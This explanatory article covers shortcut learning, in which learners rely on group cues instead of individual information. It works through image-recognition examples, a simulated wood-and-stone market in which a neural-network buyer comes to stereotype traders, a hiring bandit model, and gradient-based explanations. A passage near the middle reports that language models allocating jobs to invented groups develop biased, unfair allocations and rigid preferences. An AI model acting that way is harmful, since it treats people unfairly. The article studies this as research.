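# Shortcut learning: when learners rely on group-level cues over individual structure

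## Group cues, individual information and what counts as a shortcut

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a learning system to settle on a rule that works on the examples it learned from but fails in cases where the intended rule would have succeeded. The best-known cases come from image recognition. It can also happen when a system has to predict the behavior of many individuals who each belong to a group. Here, a learner is anything that changes its predictions in response to examples, such as a person getting to know new colleagues, a rat in a maze, or a neural network, which is a program whose numerical settings an algorithm adjusts until its outputs match the training examples.

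A group cue is an input that many individuals share and correlates with how they behave, such as the colour of a uniform, an accent or a demographic label. Individual information, such as a name, a face, an identity number or a record of past behaviour, distinguishes one member of a group from the others. Individuation means predicting someone's behaviour from individual information rather than from their group. Members who behave in the way most common in their group are majority members, and the rest are minority members. These terms don't depend on the group's size, so someone from a very small ethnic group can still be a majority member. Population size, N, is the number of distinct individuals the learner has to predict.

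### Where the term comes from

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the term its present meaning. It sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples of the same kind, which is overfitting. A shortcut passes both tests but fails on out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically from the training set, while the intended rule works on all three.

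Geirhos and colleagues give the toy example of a network that learns to tell stars from moons. In every training picture, the stars are at the top right or bottom left and the moons are at the top left or bottom right. The network could use at least three features to tell them apart: shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. It used position, and when the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance. Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the right answer, and the researchers acknowledge that which rule counts as intended depends on the people who set the task.

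The standard example with real photographs comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, van Horn and Perona, 2018), which reports the results of running pictures of cows through a commercial image tagger. The tagger labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water, beach and seashore, and did not include cow. Grass is a group cue here because many pictures share it and most of those pictures contain the same few animals. The animal's outline is the individual information.

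The same researchers then measured the effect with wildlife cameras, which stay in one place, so each location has its own nearly constant background. A network trained on ten locations misclassified 19% of new images from those locations and 41% of images from nine unfamiliar ones in the same region. Cropping the images to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%. The rate for unfamiliar locations was still more than double the rate for familiar ones, so scenery outside the crop cannot be the whole explanation. Lighting, camera type and the mix of species also differed between locations.

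Larger models still have this problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models that take both pictures and text on 124 questions about images with a misleading element, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. No model scored above 37.9%, while random guessing would score 40.7%. The scores were this low partly because the questions were chosen from the errors of one of the models, GPT-4o. Scores were higher on newly generated images with the same misleading elements, but every model still did at least 30 points worse than on ordinary questions. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) starts from the same problem, but its introduction asserts that the problem exists without measuring it.

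### When using a group cue is a mistake

Someone who sees a large brown shape far off in a pasture can reasonably guess "cow", so using a group cue is not in itself an error. It becomes a shortcut if the learner ignores better individual information, or if the correlation between the cue and the category does not hold where people rely on the prediction.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, build this distinction into their measurements. They generate artificial data with two features. The core feature predicts the label more reliably, and the shortcut feature is easier for a network to extract. Because the two features correlate, even the best possible classifier leans on the shortcut feature to some extent. The researchers therefore count only the excess:

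shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

The same idea applies to predictions about people. A learner that sees only a stranger's group label is unbiased if it relies entirely on that label, because the optimal predictor does too. Relying entirely on the label is a large bias if the learner has already watched that person fifty times, because the optimal predictor then hardly needs it.

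What counts as "better" information also depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses a dataset of landbirds and waterbirds, in which waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. The water is a spurious feature if the task is to classify birds by their bodies, but if the task is to classify them by habitat, the water is relevant and the plumage is spurious. The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Waterbirds do spend more time near water, whereas a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of collection. The same distinction applies to group cues. A guild may really consist mostly of wood sellers, or a learner may have met its members only on days when they sold wood.

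Researchers do not agree on a single test for whether a correlation is spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found four grounds for calling one spurious, with some papers giving more than one ground. The correlation does not generalise to new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), causes social or ethical harm (80), or is one a human would not use (53). Only 12 papers used the statistician's definition, under which a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. That definition would rule out some useful predictors. Brightness at night, for example, predicts the tides quite well because the moon drives both.

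A correlation that fails in use is spurious on the first of those grounds. Ignoring individual information that the learner has is closer to the excess reliance that Hermann and colleagues measure. Harm is a separate matter, because a person may object to being judged by a demographic label even when the label predicts accurately and nothing better is available.

### Two wood sellers and one stone seller

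In a hypothetical group of traders, two in three always sell wood and one in three always sells stone. These are the proportions of wood and stone specialists in the simulated market in *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (Gelpí, Tang and colleagues, 2025). A learner who predicts what each trader will bring using the rule "this group sells wood" will be right about every wood seller and wrong about every stone seller.

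| What the predictor uses | Overall | Majority members | Minority members |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss (chance) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The group only (group baseline) | 67% | 100% | 0% |
| Each individual's record (individual ceiling) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The group baseline is the best accuracy that a predictor can reach if it knows only the group cue. Guessing "wood" two times in three, to match the proportions, is right for 56% of the traders (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3), which is worse than always guessing "wood". The individual ceiling is the best accuracy that any predictor can reach with individual information as well. If each trader brings the usual good on only nine days in ten, the ceiling drops from 100% to 90% and the group baseline drops to 63%.

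On this ladder, the group cue raises accuracy 17 points above chance, and individuation could add the remaining 33. An overall score between the group baseline and perfect accuracy is ambiguous. A learner that scores 80% may be right about 80% of both kinds of trader, or about all the majority members and only 40% of the minority members. Only the second pattern suggests reliance on the group. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever subgroup the model handles worst. The rule "this group sells wood" has a worst-group accuracy of zero.

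In the stars and moons example, position and shape fitted the training pictures equally well, so the data gave no basis for preferring shape. In the trading case, however, the individual rule beats the group rule on the training data by 33 points, so a learner that stays at the group baseline leaves known errors uncorrected. In discussing fairness, Geirhos and colleagues list a similar shortcut strategy, in which a model concentrates on the larger group in a dataset, leaving high error rates for smaller ones.

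Minority members matter to the diagnosis because the two sources of information disagree about them. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) applied the same principle to images. They trained networks on pictures in which several cues, such as colour, shape and size, each predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on pictures in which the cues conflicted. The networks answered almost entirely by colour. In two of the three network designs, accuracy on the other cues fell to 33.3%, which is chance with three classes. On photographs of faces, where age, gender and ethnicity had all predicted the label, the networks relied most on ethnicity, though less completely than they had relied on colour.

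Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, note that the field still has no unified formal definition, and propose one that rests on such conflicts. It compares two features by looking at pairs of examples. For each pair, score 1 if the model gives both examples the same answer and 0 if it does not, then subtract 1 if the true answers are the same. Let S(group) be the average over pairs that differ in the group feature and agree in the individual one, and S(individual) the average over pairs that do the reverse. The group feature is a shortcut relative to the individual one if S(group) is the smaller, and

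shortcut bias = (S(individual) − S(group)) / 2

To apply this to the traders, add a second group of the same size in which two members in three sell stone. Two wood sellers from different groups should get the same answer, but the group rule gives them different ones, so S(group) is −1. A wood seller and a stone seller from the same group should get different answers, but the group rule gives them the same one, so S(individual) is +1. The bias is 1, the maximum. A learner that uses each trader's own record scores 0 on both kinds of pair and has no bias. Under this definition, the same group label can be a shortcut for one learner and harmless for another.

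### Predicting a person and predicting an average

"Group-level prediction" can mean predicting a person from their group, as the rule about wood does, or predicting the group's average. An insurer setting aside money for next year's claims needs the average but doesn't need to know which customers will crash.

A model can predict a group's average correctly while being wrong about every person in it. Suppose four traders bring 2, 4, 6 and 8 loads of wood a week. A model that predicts 5 loads for each of them gets the average exactly right but is wrong about all four, by one load or by three. Similarly, if two traders sell wood and two sell stone, a model that assigns each trader the wrong good correctly predicts that half the group sells wood but is wrong about every trader. The errors cancel in the average, so matching a group's average is no evidence that a model can predict anyone in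 the group.

The best guesses about individuals also don't add up to the right group average. If two-thirds of a group's traders sell wood and the rest sell stone, someone who knows only the group will be right most often by guessing wood for every trader. But a buyer who used those guesses to plan storage would expect no stone, when a third of the traders bring it. For planning, it is better to assign each trader a 67% probability of selling wood. That gets the group's total about right, although no single trader sells wood two-thirds of the time.

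### Variation between groups and within them

Statisticians describe how much there is to predict by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. It splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = variance between group means + average variance within groups

A second group of four traders joins the first four, bringing 4, 6, 8 and 10 loads. The group means are 5 and 7 and the overall mean is 6, so the variance between groups is 1. Each trader is one or three loads from their group's mean, so the variance within each group is 5 and the total variance is 6.

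A learner that knows only the traders' overall mean predicts 6 for everyone and has an average squared error of 6. Knowing each trader's group removes the between-group part and lowers the error to 5. The error cannot go below 5 while the learner treats all members of a group alike, however much data it collects on the two groups. Only a learner that distinguishes between individual members can reduce it further, and only to the extent that their differences are stable. Some of the variation within a group usually comes from the same person behaving differently from day to day, which a record of past behaviour will not remove.

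The share of variance between groups is therefore a quick measure of how much a group cue can help, but it can look very different from the gain in accuracy. In the earlier example of wood and stone sellers in two mirrored groups, coding wood as 1 and stone as 0 gives group means of 2/3 and 1/3, a between-group variance of 1/36 and a total variance of 1/4. The group label accounts for one-ninth of the variance, about 11%, yet it raises accuracy from 50% to 67%.

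### Four explanations

There are four main explanations for why learners stay near the group baseline when they have the data and the capacity to go higher.

- Expectations can make the group pattern come true: if buyers expect wood from everyone, the stone sellers may start bringing wood.
- A learner may pick up one regularity that hundreds of individuals share sooner than it picks up hundreds of separate facts, and the early rule then shapes what it learns afterwards.
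- The group average may be the right inference about someone whom the learner has seen only once or twice.
- Memory and attention are limited, and one fact per group takes up less of them than one fact per person.

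## The view that expectations make the group pattern come true

A learner's predictions can change the people it is trying to predict. In an example from Gelpí and colleagues, someone who believes that their partner likes cleaning and dislikes cooking will tend to offer to cook. The partner then does more of the cleaning and is more likely to offer to clean next time, even if they had no preference to begin with. The belief has then produced the evidence that supports it.

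Psychologists use the term behavioural confirmation for cases where an expectation about someone leads that person to act as expected. In a 1982 experiment, Skrypnek and Snyder paired male and female students and had them divide up stereotypically masculine and feminine tasks without meeting face to face. The men gave their partners more of the masculine tasks when they believed the partner was a man. Afterwards, the women they had taken for men chose more masculine tasks for themselves.

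Those students already had ideas about men and women. Gelpí and colleagues built the simulated market of wood and stone sellers to test whether the same process can begin among learners that start with no ideas about anyone.

### The rules of the market

Traders collect wood and stone and try to sell them. A single buyer, called the market decider, guesses which good a trader is about to sell, and the sale goes through only if the guess is right. On each turn a trader takes one of seven actions: chopping wood, mining stone, building a house, or buying or selling either good. The trader's skill determines how often the first three succeed.

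| Type of trader | Chopping succeeds | Mining succeeds | Building succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chopper | 75% | 25% | 5% |
| Miner | 25% | 75% | 5% |
| Builder | 10% | 10% | 95% |

A successful sale uses two units and earns the trader 1 point. Buying a unit costs 2 points and requires no guess from the decider. Building a house uses one unit of each good and earns 15 points. The decider gains 1 point for each completed sale, loses 1 point for a wrong guess, and loses 0.3 points for a correct guess if the trader doesn't have enough goods to deliver. The analysis focuses on choppers and miners.

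Every trader is a separate neural network, and so is the decider. All of them learn by reinforcement: they try out actions, and a training algorithm makes the more rewarding ones more likely. *Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents* treats these agents as a model of bounded rationality because they are limited by how they learn, whereas many game-theory models assume that players choose optimally. Each agent in the market has one network that chooses actions and another that estimates how much reward the current situation is worth. Both have three layers, of 64, 128 and 64 units.

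A trader's network receives six numbers describing its own wood, stone and coins. It receives nothing about the decider's expectations, so it can learn about them only from which sales succeed. The decider's network receives only the trader's identity code, a string of 16 binary digits. There are 65,536 such strings, enough for each trader to have its own. The code contains no record of past sales, so the decider's network has to store whatever it learns about a particular trader in its settings.

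### The decider can learn individuals

In the first study, the researchers assigned the codes at random, so no part of a code was related to skill. The decider could do well only by learning about each trader individually, and in a population of 300, its guesses matched the trader's skill 95% of the time. Larger populations took longer to learn, but the final accuracy was about the same. For traders the decider had never met, its accuracy stayed at 50%, because their codes gave no information about their skill.

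The 95% figure measures how often the guess matches what the trader is good at. It equals the decider's accuracy only if traders sell what they are good at, which they mostly did in this study.

This result shows that the network had enough capacity and information to learn 300 separate traders, so a lack of either cannot explain what follows.

### Adding a group label

In the second study, the researchers tied three of the 16 digits to skill, so that those digits worked as a group label. Half of the traders with a given label had the same specialism, and a quarter had each of the other two. A group known for chopping therefore had twice as many choppers as miners, and the reverse was true of a group known for mining. The rest of the code still identified each trader.

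The decider quickly learned to expect wood from the mostly chopping group and stone from the mostly mining group. It almost always guessed majority members' skills correctly but was often wrong about minority members. The traders' behaviour then shifted towards these guesses. Compared with traders in the random-code study, minority members directed 21 percentage points less of their collecting, and 11 points less of their selling, to the good they were skilled at. Majority members directed slightly more to the good they were skilled at, by about 6.5 points in collecting and 4 in selling.

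The success rates probably explain why collecting shifted more than selling. A miner needs about 2.7 turns to mine two units of stone and 8 to chop two units of wood. A miner who sells equal amounts of both therefore spends three turns chopping for every turn mining.

Stereotyping grew with the number of traders. In the smallest population, the decider still judged most minority members by their own skill, and its guesses matched skill only 8 points less often for them than for majority members. In a population of 600, its guesses about minority members were almost exclusively stereotypic. The size of the smallest population is unclear, though this does not change the direction of the effect. The published paper's text describes mostly skill-based guessing at a size of 30, while a figure caption describes a similar pattern at 100, and the 2024 preprint by Gelpí and colleagues contains the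 same two numbers. The two statements may both be correct, since the researchers tested four sizes and their text mentions 30, 100, 300 and 600.

Majority members earned 1.36 points more than comparable traders in the random-code study, while minority members earned 3.62 points less. The average loss across everyone was only 0.13 points, so someone who looked only at the total would think the market worked almost as well as before.

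### How confirmation removes the evidence about individuals

For a miner in a mostly chopping group, the process runs as follows.

1. The decider learns that traders with this label usually sell wood.
2. It guesses "wood" when the miner comes to sell, and the miner's attempts to sell stone fail.
3. The miner sometimes has wood to sell, and those sales succeed.
4. The miner's network learns to chop and sell wood more often, despite being bad at chopping.
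5. The decider now sees a trader with this label selling wood, which is what it expected, and its guess becomes firmer.

The rules of the game allow a rough estimate of how firm the expectation has to be before it pays to conform. Suppose that the decider guesses "stone" for this miner with probability p, and that a wrong guess costs the miner only the turn. Leaving aside houses and the lower weight that the algorithm gives to later rewards, the average number of turns per completed sale is

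stone: 2.7 + 1/p

wood: 8 + 1/(1 − p)

Stone remains the better choice until p falls to about 0.15. A miner therefore has little reason to take up chopping under a mild expectation, but a strong reason under a near-certain one. Networks that learn by trial and error will not switch at exactly that point. Wherever they switch, being misjudged greatly slows a miner's sales. A miner can complete a sale every 3.7 turns if the decider always expects stone, but only every 9 turns if it always expects wood.

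As minority members conform, their individual records become less useful. This would happen in the previous section's group, which has two wood sellers for every stone seller, if the stone sellers sometimes brought wood.

| How often stone sellers bring wood | Always guessing "wood" | Best guess for each individual | Gain from individuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67% | 100% | 33 points |
| 25% of the time | 75% | 92% | 17 points |
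| 50% of the time | 83% | 83% | none |
| 75% of the time | 92% | 92% | none |

Once stone sellers bring wood at least half the time, "wood" is the best guess for every member of the group. A learner with a perfect memory for individuals would then predict sales no better than one that knows only the group label. The group rule is no longer a shortcut for predicting sales, though it is still wrong about what a third of the traders are good at.

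The group-label study probably did not get that far. Traders in the random-code study rarely offered the good they were bad at collecting, so even after a drop of 11 points, minority members would still offer their own good most of the time. A decider that answered by group therefore missed reward it could have earned by learning the individuals. The 11 points seem to be an average over the four population sizes, and conformity may have gone further in the largest ones. Even so, the missed reward suggests that confirmation was only part of the reason the decider kept using the group rule.

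### Replacing the traders

The third study continued with the trained networks from the second. The researchers replaced the traders, a fifth at a time, with untrained ones whose skills were unrelated to their label. By the end, every group had as many choppers as miners. The researchers then replaced the decider too.

Differences in behaviour grew while differences in skill disappeared. A new miner in a group known for wood met a decider that already expected wood, and learned to behave accordingly. Between the initial and final replacements, the gap in behaviour between traders whose skill matched their group's reputation and mismatched traders widened by at least 21 points in both collecting and selling. By the end, the mismatched traders spent most of their collecting effort on the good they were bad at, and sold the two goods at similar rates.

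That is close to the third row of the table, although half of the choppers and miners were misfits instead of a third. If the traders who fitted nearly always sold the expected good, the group rule would have been right about 75% of the time, and knowing the individuals would have added almost nothing. If everyone had sold by skill, the label would have predicted what they sold no better than chance.

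The new decider began with no expectations but learned the same stereotypes, because it was learning from traders who had already adapted to its predecessor. The convention survived because the researchers never replaced everyone at once.

Gelpí and colleagues also tested the decider on traders it had never met. It expected most of them to follow their group's pattern, and this expected share was higher than the true share of traders with that skill. While the true share was two-thirds, this was not a mistake in itself, since it brought the decider closer to the group baseline. As the true share fell to one-half, the guesses stayed the same and became harder to justify by skill, but the decider's experience of actual sales still supported them.

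Once the skills behind the convention had gone, the average reward fell 1.39 points below its level in the group-label study, more than ten times the small loss that the label had caused at first. Part of this fall presumably comes from the larger number of misfits.

On this basis, the researchers warn against reading differences in behaviour as differences in nature. They mention the "gender-equality paradox", the observation that occupations are more segregated by gender in more gender-equal countries. Some authors take this pattern as a sign of what men and women prefer when free to choose. The simulation shows that a stable difference can exist without any underlying difference in skill, but it contains no data on careers, so it cannot show which explanation of the paradox is right.

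### People in the same market

For the fourth study, Gelpí and colleagues recruited 447 adults online to play one side of the market. The other side was recorded from a single run of the replacement study, before any replacements, after two rounds of them, or after all five. The researchers dropped a few participants whose answers looked careless or repetitive.

The 210 participants in the final sample each played a trader from the minority group for 200 turns, with the same success rates as the simulated choppers and miners. When the recorded decider expected the wrong good, the odds that participants would bring the good they were skilled at were about a tenth of the odds when it expected the right one, and this difference grew over the session. People therefore conform to a firm expectation much as the networks do, even when that means doing work they are bad at.

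The 213 deciders watched aliens come to market and guessed what each was bringing. Each alien's body colour indicated its group, and a 12-pixel name tag identified the individual. The odds that a guess matched the alien's skill were about seven times higher for majority members than for minority members, and this gap widened with practice.

It is less clear that these participants were neglecting individual information. Each made 150 guesses about aliens drawn from a population of 300. If every alien had been equally likely to appear, only about 32 of those guesses would have concerned an alien the participant had already met. Some aliens traded more often than others, so the real number was higher, but for most guesses the colour was probably the best information available. The task tests how people judge strangers and provides little evidence about whether they would keep using colour to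 judge someone they knew well.

The participants also thought the pattern was real. Those who saw the market after two rounds of replacement overestimated the share of a group with its typical skill by 6 percentage points, and those who saw it after all five rounds overestimated it by 19. Participants could see what the aliens brought but not how good the aliens were at collecting it, so the error came from inferring skill from behaviour. On average, participants rated the aliens' world as slightly more fair than unfair.

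Stereotyping was not meaningfully related to two common attitude measures, system justification (the tendency to defend existing social arrangements) and social dominance orientation (a preference for some groups ranking above others). Participants who scored higher on a scale of concern for social justice distinguished less between majority and minority members because they made more errors about the majority. They were no more accurate about the minority.

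These results support the researchers' claim that stereotyping does not need a hostile motive. But the study used purple and yellow aliens, so participants had no group of their own to defend. This makes it a weak test of how much hostile motives contribute to stereotypes about real people.

### Groups that nobody samples

A learner's expectations can also determine whom it observes. Komiyama and Noda (2020) studied this in a model of hiring in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*. Statistical discrimination means judging someone by a visible trait because the trait correlates with the quality that matters. The model is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and finds out the payoff of only the option it chose.

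In each round, a new firm chooses one worker from several candidates. It can see each candidate's group and some characteristics, such as exam scores, but it learns a worker's skill only after the hire. The true relation between characteristics and skill is

skill = characteristics × weight + chance

The firms have no prejudice, and the groups do not differ. The weight is the same for both groups, but the firms do not know this. They estimate it separately for each group from the pooled records of all past hires, and each firm then hires the candidate with the highest predicted skill.

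Suppose the first few hires from the smaller group turn out badly by chance, and firms estimate the weight for that group at half its true value. If firms judge candidates on a single characteristic, a candidate from that group now has to score twice as high as the best candidate from the larger group to look equally good. If that never happens, no firm hires from the group again, and the estimate never improves. Komiyama and Noda call this perpetual underestimation. An estimate that is too high would correct itself, because firms would hire from the group and see those hires do worse than expected.

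How often it happens depends on the balance between the groups. If one candidate from each group applies in every round, the larger group's candidate is sometimes weak enough that the smaller group's candidate gets the job, and that hire supplies new data. The total loss from hiring the wrong people then grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires, so four times as many hires produce about twice the loss.

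If the larger group sends many candidates, one of them is nearly always good enough to win. Komiyama and Noda consider a single characteristic and one candidate per round from the smaller group. They prove that if the larger group sends just slightly more candidates than the base-2 logarithm of the number of hires (about ten for 1,000 hires), the smaller group has a substantial chance of permanent exclusion, and the expected loss grows nearly in proportion to the number of hires. In their simulations, with 4,000 runs of 1,000 hires, lasting exclusion was rare with two candidates from each group and became more frequent as the larger group's number rose to 10, 30 and 100.

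The remedies in the model all supply the missing observations. One is a subsidy for hiring from groups about which firms know little, which ends once the data are good enough. Another is the Rooney Rule, which requires firms to interview at least one candidate from each group. The rule prevents permanent exclusion when interviews are informative enough, but a permanent rule can keep out one of the two best candidates, who often both come from the larger group. In the simulations, applying the rule for 100 rounds and then lifting it made hiring fairer and losses smaller.

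Extra observation would help the miner in the simulated market less than it would help workers in the hiring model. The decider in the market does not choose whom it meets and already sees every trader who tries to sell. If a miner has already conformed to the decider's expectations, meeting it would only give the decider more examples of a miner selling wood. The workers in the hiring model take no action, so a single hire reveals something true about their skill. Komiyama and Noda point out that the two processes could combine, because workers who expect to be passed over have less reason to train.

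### Adaptive exploration in people and language models

Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2021) give a similar account of stereotypes in general in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*. Exploration here means trying options whose value is still uncertain instead of using the one that looks best so far. Gelpí and colleagues cite this work for the finding that bad first experiences can lead to lasting avoidance of a group, which prevents further learning.

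The behaviour is sensible for the individual, as a hypothetical example shows. A newcomer moves to a town with four groups, whose members are each helpful four times in five. The newcomer asks one member of each group for help and afterwards returns only to the groups that helped. The chance that at least one group fails to help is 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). The newcomer loses almost nothing by avoiding that group, because the others are just as good, but wrongly believes that its members are unhelpful and will have no occasion to discover the mistake.

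Language models can produce the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a task from psychology in which models assigned jobs to members of invented demographic groups. The groups did not differ, yet the models developed biases about them and sorted them into different jobs. The models' allocations were less fair than those of human participants, and newer and larger models were worse. Because the groups were invented, the models cannot have learned these particular biases from their training text.

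It is less certain that the models were exploring adaptively. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that language models in bandit tasks turn small, accidental asymmetries into stable preferences that new evidence then does little to change. The models explored too little when uncertainty made information most valuable. If the same rigidity operates when models assign jobs, a group could lose its chances over something as trivial as the order of options in a prompt. More capable models would not necessarily be less prone to this, which would fit Wu and colleagues' finding about newer and larger models.

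### What starts the loop

Feedback explains well why a group pattern persists, but it explains much less well why the learner adopted that pattern in the first place, because the same feedback can also sustain individuation. If the decider expects stone from every miner and wood from every chopper, all of them do best by bringing what they are good at, and the decider's guesses come true. This happened in the random-code study. With the group label present, the group-based and individual-based arrangements are both self-sustaining, and feedback strengthens whichever expectation the decider forms first. The individual-based arrangement yields more reward overall.

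The results for different population sizes support this reading. Small and large markets had the same rewards, label and pressure to conform, but in the small ones the decider still based its guesses about most minority members on their own skill. The main difference was that small markets had fewer individuals to learn, so the decider had a better chance of learning them before the traders adapted. Gelpí and colleagues give the same explanation, that the decider picks up the label before it learns the individuals and the traders adapt to what it has learned so far.

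In another model of coordination, presented in *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms*, reinforcement learners used visible markers to solve coordination problems, and group size mostly did not affect the results. The markers helped only if the agents' standards for a satisfactory payoff were neither too low nor too high, and they became irrelevant when one way of coordinating was better than the other. In the wood and stone market, by contrast, the label prevailed even though a miner would have done far better selling stone. *Ethnic markers* examines whether agents can use a marker to coordinate at all. In the market, agents can rely on either the label or individual information, which takes longer to learn as the population grows. This may be why size matters there.

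### A control with traders who never adapt

A direct test would keep the group label and the identity codes but fix the traders' behaviour, so that miners always sell stone and choppers always sell wood, whatever the decider guesses. The random-code study removed the label and left the traders free to adapt, so it is not a direct test.

If the decider began by stereotyping minority members and later reached about 95% for them too, the traders' conformity would explain why the stereotype lasts. If it stayed near the group rule after the same amount of training, the way the network learns would be enough to sustain the stereotype, and confirmation would only strengthen it. A slow recovery would suggest that both contribute. The researchers could also let the traders start adapting at different points in the decider's training, to find out how much training it needs beforehand to learn about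 individuals.

Gelpí and colleagues describe no such control run in their main text. The closest is a task in which people guessed what recorded aliens would bring. The aliens could not react, yet participants' stereotyping still grew over the session. But the recording came from traders who had already adapted to a decider, and most of the aliens were strangers to the person guessing. The workers in Komiyama and Noda's model do not adapt either, but the firms' own choices stop them from collecting data, which a control would have to avoid.

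Image recognition offers indirect evidence that shortcut learning does not require feedback. The tagger in the previous section failed to recognise a cow on a beach, even though its expectation that cows stand on grass could not change how the cow looked. In such cases, though, the background may predict the training labels nearly as well as the animal does, whereas a decider facing traders with fixed behaviour would keep losing reward by relying on the group label.

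## The view that group cues win because they are learned first

If the traders in the simulated market never adapted, the decider might still rely on the group label because it learned the label first. Its remaining error might then be too small for it to learn about the individual traders.

Networks usually learn by gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm calculates how a small change in each of the network's settings would affect the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. It then moves every setting slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands of times.

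### Why networks fit shared patterns first

A step that corrects the output for one example also changes the outputs for others. The neural tangent kernel measures this spillover for every pair of examples. If f(x) is the network's output for example x, and ∇f(x) lists how much that output would change with a small change in each setting, the kernel is

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

A large positive value means that raising the output for one example also raises it a lot for the other.

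The kernel also splits the network's errors into patterns that shrink independently of each other, which mathematicians call eigenvectors. In the market, one pattern might be that the output for "wood" is too low for everyone in one group and too high for everyone in the other. Another might concern a single miner. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, λ, which sets how quickly training removes the error along it. After t steps with a step size of η,

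remaining error = initial error × exp(−ηλt)

With η at 0.001, this leaves the following shares of the initial error.

| Eigenvalue | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 10 | 74% | 5% | almost 0% |
| 1 | 97% | 74% | 5% |

Patterns that many examples share tend to have large eigenvalues, because the corrections for those examples all push the settings the same way. What the decider learns about one wood seller's group label also helps with every other wood seller who has that label. What it learns about one identity code helps mainly with one trader, so the label's head start should grow with the population.

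The formula dates from 2019 and is exact only for squared-error loss and extremely wide networks, whose kernel stays fixed during training. Lim, Kim and Moon applied it to shortcuts in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026). They analysed a linear network, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, on data in which most examples fall into clusters that share the shortcut feature. Directions that point towards large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first. They also checked which parts of an image the leading patterns depended on in a small nonlinear network. These were a corner patch in pictures of digits, the background in pictures of birds, and the edges of the face or the background in a hair-colour task.

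Li and colleagues studied a network that had to tell tinted images of the digits 0 to 4 from those of 5 to 9, where 90% of each class had the same tint. They found that the split by colour explained 25.4% of the variance in the images and the split by digit class explained 16.6%, and that the network learned colour first.

### How an early cue can starve later ones

The formula describes a delay, which more training should overcome. *Gradient starvation* is a proposed explanation for why more training may not be enough. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed a fuller theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

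It depends on the loss that most classifiers use. For a choice between two answers, the logistic loss on one example is log(1 + exp(−m)), where the margin m is positive if the network is right and grows with its confidence. The strength with which the example pulls on the network's output is

pull = 1 / (1 + exp(m))

At a margin of 0, when the network gives both classes equal probability, the pull is 0.50. If an easy cue raises the margin to 4, the pull falls to 0.018, so every other feature that could have helped with this example receives about 28 times less signal.

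Pezeshki and colleagues prove that, in a simplified network with two features whose learning is linked, strengthening the dominant feature lowers the network's final response to the other. They also trained a network to separate two crescents of points, and it learned a curved boundary that followed both. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just pass between the crescents, the network used only horizontal position. Longer training and several standard adjustments didn't restore the curve.

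A proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty for large outputs, which prevents extreme confidence in the easy cue. In a test of recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, blond men made up only 0.85% of the training examples. The penalty raised accuracy on this group from 40% to 83%, while overall accuracy fell from 95% to 92%. Hair colour was visible in the photographs, so the standard loss was at least partly responsible for the low accuracy on blond men.

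A second test, on tinted digits, is less clear. The penalty raised accuracy from 24% to 68% when the researchers reversed the relation between colour and label. But they had deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so digit shape predicted only 75% of the labels in the training data and was a weaker cue than colour, which predicted about 85%.

Starvation requires the early cue to be nearly sufficient, and a group label often isn't. In the group with two wood sellers for every stone seller, a learner that knows only the label should settle on a two-thirds probability of wood. The margin is then 0.69 for each wood seller and −0.69 for each stone seller, and their pulls are 0.33 and 0.67. These pulls cancel for the label because there are twice as many wood sellers, but each trader still pulls strongly on the settings that respond to their own code, so with this loss the learner should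 go on to learn individuals.

The decider in the market learned from rewards, so the calculation is different. Suppose that a miner always brings stone, and that the decider guesses "stone" with probability p, gaining 1 point if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. The average reward is 2p − 1. It changes at a rate of 2p(1 − p) with respect to the network's output, measured as log-odds. That rate is 0.50 when p is one-half but only 0.04 when p is 0.02, where the gradient of the logistic loss would still be 0.98 in size. A learner that adjusts its guesses by gradient steps on reward could therefore get stuck with a near-certain group expectation, because it hardly ever tries the guess that would earn the point. A mechanism that encourages exploration, which this calculation leaves out, could get it unstuck.

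### Cues that are easy to extract

A cue's predictivity is how well it predicts the label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract and use it. The two are often correlated in real data, so Hermann and colleagues varied them separately in 2023.

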